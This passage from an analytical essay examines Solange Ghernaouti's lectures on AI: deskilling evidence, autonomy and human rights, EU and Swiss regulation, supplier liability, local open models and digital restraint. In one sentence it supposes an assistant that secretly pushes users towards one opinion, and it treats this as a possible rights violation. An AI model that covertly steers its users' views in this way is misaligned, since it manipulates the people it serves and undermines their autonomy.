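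*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 17 per cent worse in a later exam without it than pupils who had never had it. A version that gave hints and withheld the answers largely removed the harm. This result fits poorly with Ghernaouti's account, which treats the loss of know-how as a consequence of the technology's spread, because the harm in this experiment depended mostly on the tool's design.

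All these participants were learning something new, while Ghernaouti speaks of people losing know-how they already have. The nearest evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. The AI was also an image detector, not a chatbot.

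### Free will and human rights

Ghernaouti connects the two processes when she asks whether AI is gradually confiscating free will, because software influences more and more of what people decide and do. Her slide on this refers to the "confiscation" of speech and of the capacities to create, decide and act, and above that to an "atrophy" of people's power to be. "Confiscation" implies that someone else is taking something from people, whereas "atrophy" implies that they are losing it through their own disuse.

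Ghernaouti is describing autonomy, the ability to decide for one's own reasons, rather than debating whether free will exists. Influence alone does not remove autonomy, since a driver who follows a navigation app still chose the destination. She told her 2023 audience that whoever controls geolocation controls movement. That is true of the driver only if the app hides something, such as a payment from a petrol station on the route, or if the driver can no longer find the way without it. The term "confiscation" fits the first case, which is manipulation, much better than the second, which is a loss of skill.

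The same difference affects her appeal to the United Nations' 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Al Mohaize does not name the articles she listed in 2026, but the obvious candidates are Article 12 on privacy, Article 18 on freedom of thought and Article 19 on freedom of opinion. In The Breaker's *Freedom of thought is freedom from manipulation*, a human rights lawyer traces freedom of thought to the Declaration and says it includes the rights to keep one's thoughts private and to be free from manipulation.

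On that interpretation, an assistant that secretly pushes its users towards one opinion could violate a right. Someone who lets a chatbot write every letter and forgets how to write one has lost something, but nobody has wronged that person unless an employer or a school left no other choice. Other rights in the Declaration support the use of AI, such as the right to seek and receive information in Article 19 and the right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits in Article 27. A blind person who uses AI to describe photographs aloud gains autonomy. Ghernaouti would probably not object to that use, since she told a listener in 2023 that she wanted a "reasoned and reasonable" digital technology that respects people's rights.

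### The listener who asked for scientific sources

According to Veron, Ghernaouti told this listener in October 2023 that such work exists but struggles for funding, which often comes from the dominant firms. That does not answer the question. A listener cannot check studies that she does not name, and researchers who agree with her may also lack evidence. Scarce funding could explain why there are few studies, but not why she named none of them. She was speaking late in a long evening, and a student summarised her answer, so she may have said more.

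Her point about money has some basis. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, found that more than half of the AI professors whose funding they could trace at four leading universities had received support from large technology firms. Such funding can steer research without anyone falsifying a result, because some questions go unfunded. Yet at Anthropic, which sells an AI coding assistant, Shen and Tamkin studied programmers and published a result that does not help sales. Public bodies also pay for critical work. Helberger, de Vreese and colleagues (2026), in *IA générative et démocratie*, examined the benefits and risks of generative AI in public debate for a committee of the Council of Europe.

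She could also have cited studies that evening. Six months earlier, Jakesch and colleagues had published *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, an experiment with 1,506 people similar to the later one in *Science Advances*. On lost skills, she could have cited *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained that operators who only supervise a machine lose the practice they need when it fails.

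## How she would regulate and limit AI

Ghernaouti does not expect legislation to prevent these harms. In her February 2026 lecture, as Al Mohaize reports it, she said that law is not enough to protect data because it cannot withstand pressure from markets and the pursuit of innovation. Her example was the reform of the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which she thought would probably reduce people's protection. She considered the battle for data protection already lost. Yet legislators, courts or voters would have to carry out most of her remedies.

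### Why she has little faith in law

The European Commission proposed the GDPR reform in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, information would count as personal data only for an organisation that could reasonably identify the person it relates to. Firms could also cite their "legitimate interest" to develop AI with personal data without asking for consent, though people could object. The Commission presented the package as a way to make European firms more competitive, which is the pressure Ghernaouti describes.

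"Lost" was too strong, though, because the reform was still a proposal when she spoke, and the European Parliament and national governments could change or reject it. Days earlier, the EU's data protection authorities had urged them not to adopt the new definition of personal data. The existing law had also already forced OpenAI to change ChatGPT. In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered the firm to stop processing Italians' data, and it took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks. The service returned with clearer information for users and a form for objecting to the use of their data in training.

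When a listener asked in 2026 whether AI needed a regulatory authority, Ghernaouti said it did, but that one would not work for now because the suppliers proclaim themselves the regulator. Leading AI firms write their own safety rules and judge whether their models meet them. But the EU's AI Act of 2024 lets the Commission fine suppliers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Such an authority may still depend on the firms to explain how their models work, which is probably a better reason for doubt than hers.

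Her criticism of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, is less convincing. According to Veron, when a listener asked in 2023 what effect the law would have, she replied that efforts to regulate digital technology lack a variety of participants and views. She mentioned "AI for good" initiatives backed by the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. She added that people still give their data, including health data, to the technology giants despite European rules.

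A consultancy's initiative is not legislation, however. The DSA deals mainly with illegal content, advertising and the risks that large platforms create. It does little to stop people from handing over data, but it bans platforms from targeting advertisements with profiles that use sensitive data, such as health information. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X 120 million euros, its first fine under the act. Les Écologistes (2026), the French green party, share Ghernaouti's objection to treating technology as an automatic answer to every problem, but they want governments to apply the DSA, the GDPR and the AI Act, which they regard as Europe's response to the digital giants.

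Ghernaouti gave her 2026 lecture on the day the AI summit in New Delhi opened, and she criticised three questions on its agenda. One was which resilience strategies could reduce the risks of agentic AI while preserving innovation. She objected that this took the purpose of AI for granted, and that "resilience" means surviving a security failure that has already happened. Another was about international cooperation for AI security, and she said only that cooperation is very difficult today on any subject. The last was how to regulate the development, deployment and use of AI. She saw in this a wish for as little regulation as possible, to leave powerful states and dominant firms room for manoeuvre.

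She has a point about the first question, since anyone who asks only how to live with a technology has already decided to adopt it. But planning for failure is ordinary security work. Hospitals keep emergency generators, and that doesn't mean they want power cuts. Her reading of the last question does not follow from its wording, which presupposes that governments will regulate, though participants at a summit can raise a question and then do little about it.

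She was more hopeful five years earlier. In *Le numérique doit réduire son empreinte environnementale*, Ghernaouti (2021) called for political will, an action plan and the precautionary principle, under which governments act against a serious risk before they have full proof of it. She thought Switzerland could become a world leader in evaluating and certifying more robust and less wasteful digital technology, and play a central part in international talks on it. Her pessimism in 2026 about data protection and AI does not directly contradict that article, which concerned the environment. But a certification scheme needs an authority that suppliers cannot capture, and by 2026 she no longer thought such an authority would work in the near term.

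### Making suppliers answer for their products

In 2023 a listener said that people cannot check everything and asked whether they could trust AI to verify data quality. Ghernaouti replied that trust would depend on whether suppliers take responsibility. In her view, they should answer for the quality, reliability and resilience of what they sell instead of leaving the risk to users and companies.

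Economists similarly argue that a firm that can prevent an accident cheaply has more reason to do so if it also pays for the damage. Under a sensible rule, the bank whose agent misread a payslip and the supplier would each pay for the failures they could have prevented.

Suppliers are unlikely to accept liability voluntarily. Ghernaouti argues that customers depend on them too much to bargain, so a regional bank could hardly insist on a liability clause in its contract. A supplier's public promise would be of little help to the bank unless a court could enforce it. She is therefore asking for liability that only law can impose, although she also says that laws are weakened under pressure.

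The two views are compatible if she means that law is insufficient rather than useless, which is how Al Mohaize words her remark on data protection. Liability also has an advantage over supervision, because the injured person can bring a case without waiting for a regulator with enough staff and courage. But firms also lobby the parliaments that write liability rules.

Recent EU law gives her reasons for both pessimism and hope. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive on AI liability because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have made it easier for victims to prove fault. However, the new Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product, so a person injured by a defect can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It applies to products that reach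 the market after 9 December 2026.

This directive also partly addresses the black-box problem. If nobody can yet trace what a system of agents does, as Ghernaouti says, a victim will struggle to prove what caused an error. Under the directive, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

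But the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, not purely financial losses. Even in an EU country, the applicant whom the bank wrongly refused a loan could not use it against the supplier. To do what Ghernaouti asks, legislators would have to extend liability to the kinds of harm that office software most often causes.

### Running open models locally

Ghernaouti recommends open-source models and locally stored data to organisations with the skills to use them. Both address a legal risk as well as a technical one. In 2023, a listener asked her about foreign software for data protection officers, the staff who oversee an organisation's use of personal data. She warned that customers don't control which law applies, since some states apply their laws beyond their borders. Under the American CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, US authorities can demand data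 that an American provider stores abroad.

Energy may be another obstacle to local AI, since she noted that some large companies were investing in small nuclear plants to secure enough power. That comparison makes local AI sound harder than it is, because training a large model takes far more computing power than running an already trained one. A hospital can download a trained model and run it on a few servers.

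When Ghernaouti gave this advice, the models an organisation could download were clearly weaker than the best commercial ones, but summarising loan files or drafting letters does not require the strongest model. The supplier of a downloaded model also cannot raise the price of the customer's existing copy or switch it off.

However, a model can be downloadable without being open in the sense Ghernaouti needs. Firms such as DeepSeek publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its answers, but usually not the data used to train it. A bank that installs such a model controls where its customers' data go, but it cannot check what shaped the model's answers, which was Ghernaouti's objection to relying on American or Chinese designers.

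The Swiss model Apertus comes closer to her ideal. The technical universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025, and Les Écologistes point to it as a public-minded alternative. The developers published the weights, code and training data, which excludes material from websites that had asked AI firms not to collect their content. Outsiders can therefore search the data for bias or planted falsehoods, though nobody could read all 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The smaller of its two versions can run on a good laptop. But even the larger one was well behind the best closed models at its release, and an organisation still has to choose between the most capable downloadable model and one whose origins it can examine.

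Apertus also needed foreign hardware. Its developers trained it in Lugano on chips designed by the American firm Nvidia and made by a Taiwanese company. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced limits on exports of advanced AI chips that would have applied to Switzerland. The Trump administration dropped them before they took effect, but the Swiss had no say in either decision. Local AI shifts part of the dependence from a monthly subscription to occasional chip purchases. This is an improvement because the chips already bought keep working even if a government blocks new ones.

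The shortage of skills is harder to overcome. Somebody has to install updates, restrict what the model can access and notice when its answers get worse. Ghernaouti recommended teaching open-source software and wanted engineers to redesign the connections between systems to spread risk instead of concentrating it in a few cloud firms. A small town that runs its own model badly may be less secure than one that rents a good service. Towns or hospitals could share a technical team, which would cost less but make them depend on one another.

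Local ownership does not make software secure. In a 2023 lecture, Ghernaouti supported her case for local software with the theft of genetic data from the American firm 23andMe, which was then in the news. The attackers got in with passwords that customers had reused on other sites, then collected data about millions of those customers' relatives. They could have done the same to a Swiss firm. Responsibility also changes when an organisation runs its own model. The EU's product liability rules exempt open-source software developed outside commercial activity, so a bank that builds on a volunteer's model may have nobody to sue. Ghernaouti's call for answerable suppliers can therefore conflict with her call for local open models.

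### Digital restraint

Local models reduce dependence on a supplier but not on AI. To reduce dependence on AI, Ghernaouti proposes digital restraint, which would limit digital technology to reasoned uses. When a listener asked her in 2023 whether society needed to strictly rank the functions that digital technology supports, she agreed that ranking uses was crucial, particularly in a crisis, when people should reserve digital technology for strictly necessary tasks. She said that many applications serve entertainment more than need. She admitted that the process could be painful and would take a strategy, an action plan and political will.

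In her 2021 article, Ghernaouti explains why she would limit uses instead of relying on more efficient machines. People may use cleaner or more efficient equipment more often, because each use takes less energy and causes less guilt. Economists call this the rebound effect. If a new chip halves the energy needed for an AI answer and people then ask three times as many questions, total consumption rises by half.

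Governments do rank uses when something is scarce. In November 2022 the Swiss government published draft rules for a severe electricity shortage, under which it could have limited electric cars to essential journeys. A democracy can therefore write such a list, but this one was for an emergency. Ranking digital uses in normal times would be much harder, because the same service can matter far more to one person than to another. A video call that is entertainment for a teenager may be a housebound pensioner's only company that day. A tax on energy or pollution would let people decide for themselves which uses are worth it, though the rich could afford to ignore it.

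It is also unclear whether Ghernaouti wants restraint by law or by personal choice. On the slide where she asks whether digital restraint would be real progress, she quotes the French farmer and essayist Pierre Rabhi, who held that society changes only if each person does. That view is hard to reconcile with her own example of the bus passenger who needs a phone to buy a ticket, because the passenger can't choose to do without the phone unless the transport company keeps a ticket machine.

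Restraint differs from a moratorium on AI development. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) quotes the letter's warning about an "out-of-control race" to build ever more powerful systems. Neither student's report mentions Ghernaouti calling for such a pause. The pause would have left existing systems in use, including those that could already replace a bank clerk's judgement or a pupil's practice. Restraint would apply to existing systems too and has no end date, but it would not stop a laboratory from building a dangerous system that few people use.

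At the end of the 2023 lecture, a listener asked whether the step backwards she was recommending would also set back science, particularly medicine. Ghernaouti replied that she was advocating "reasoned and reasonable" digital technology, not a step backwards. She said scientific progress could continue if people built systems that respect individual rights and prioritized essential activities over resource-intensive entertainment.

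On this view, a hospital would keep its scanner software and people might watch less video, which answers the crudest version of the objection. But entertainment has also paid for scientific tools. Nvidia developed its graphics chips for video games long before researchers found them good for training neural networks, the kind of software behind most current AI. A committee ranking uses by necessity in 2005 would have put games near the bottom, and might have slowed the technology that now helps doctors read scans. Limiting uses with known harms is easier to defend than limiting whole categories that merely look frivolous.

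### Who should decide

A listener asked Ghernaouti which bodies society should create to draw up the ranking. She answered mainly that the decision should not belong to suppliers, the technology giants or even certain politicians, who may not fully understand the problems. She suggested that society might start to rethink its needs once the drawbacks became unbearable, and that it had not yet reached that point. By her own account, though, waiting is a poor plan, because the longer people depend on a system, the harder it is for them to leave.

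She was more positive about consumer associations, and agreed that giving them more power could help. People increasingly notice the risks and costs that firms pass on to them by moving everything online, and she compared their resistance with campaigns over chemicals. The EU went beyond public awareness of chemicals, and since 2007 its rules have required manufacturers to supply safety data before they can sell many substances. A similar rule for AI would shift the work of proving safety from customers to suppliers, but only legislators could introduce it.

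Campaigners can also use existing laws. The Austrian lawyer Max Schrems's complaints against Facebook led the EU's highest court to strike down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020. The European Commission approved a third in 2023. Schrems could not have gone to court without the law, though Ghernaouti could cite the third agreement as evidence that law gives way to economic pressure. Consumer groups have fewer legal options in Switzerland, where they cannot easily claim damages on behalf of many people at once.

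Swiss voters can also intervene through referendums. Ghernaouti complained in October 2023 of a lack of public debate about digital technology, but four months earlier about 94 per cent of voters in Geneva had approved a right to "digital integrity" in the canton's constitution. It includes a right to a life offline, which is directly relevant to her bus passenger. In March 2021 Swiss voters rejected an electronic identity that private companies would have issued, and in September 2025 they narrowly approved a state-run version. They had objected to the proposed suppliers rather than the technology, which is close to the kind of public choice she wants.

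National rules on AI have moved more slowly. In February 2025 the Swiss government decided against a general law like the EU's AI Act. It chose to adapt existing laws, mostly sector by sector, and to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It gave its departments until the end of 2026 to prepare a draft for public consultation. Its stated aims were to strengthen Switzerland as a place for innovation, protect fundamental rights and increase public trust in AI. Ghernaouti regards calls for trust as a distraction, and would probably notice the aims about innovation and trust before the one about rights.

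Switzerland signed the convention in March 2025. The treaty shows that governments can still agree on something, despite Ghernaouti's pessimism about cooperation. It requires states to consider banning or suspending AI uses they judge incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, which is closer to the restraint she calls for than to a pause in training. But its duties apply most directly to public authorities and companies acting for them. Each state decides how to deal with the risks from other companies, so the Swiss parliament will determine through national law whether the convention makes the suppliers she worries about answerable in Switzerland.
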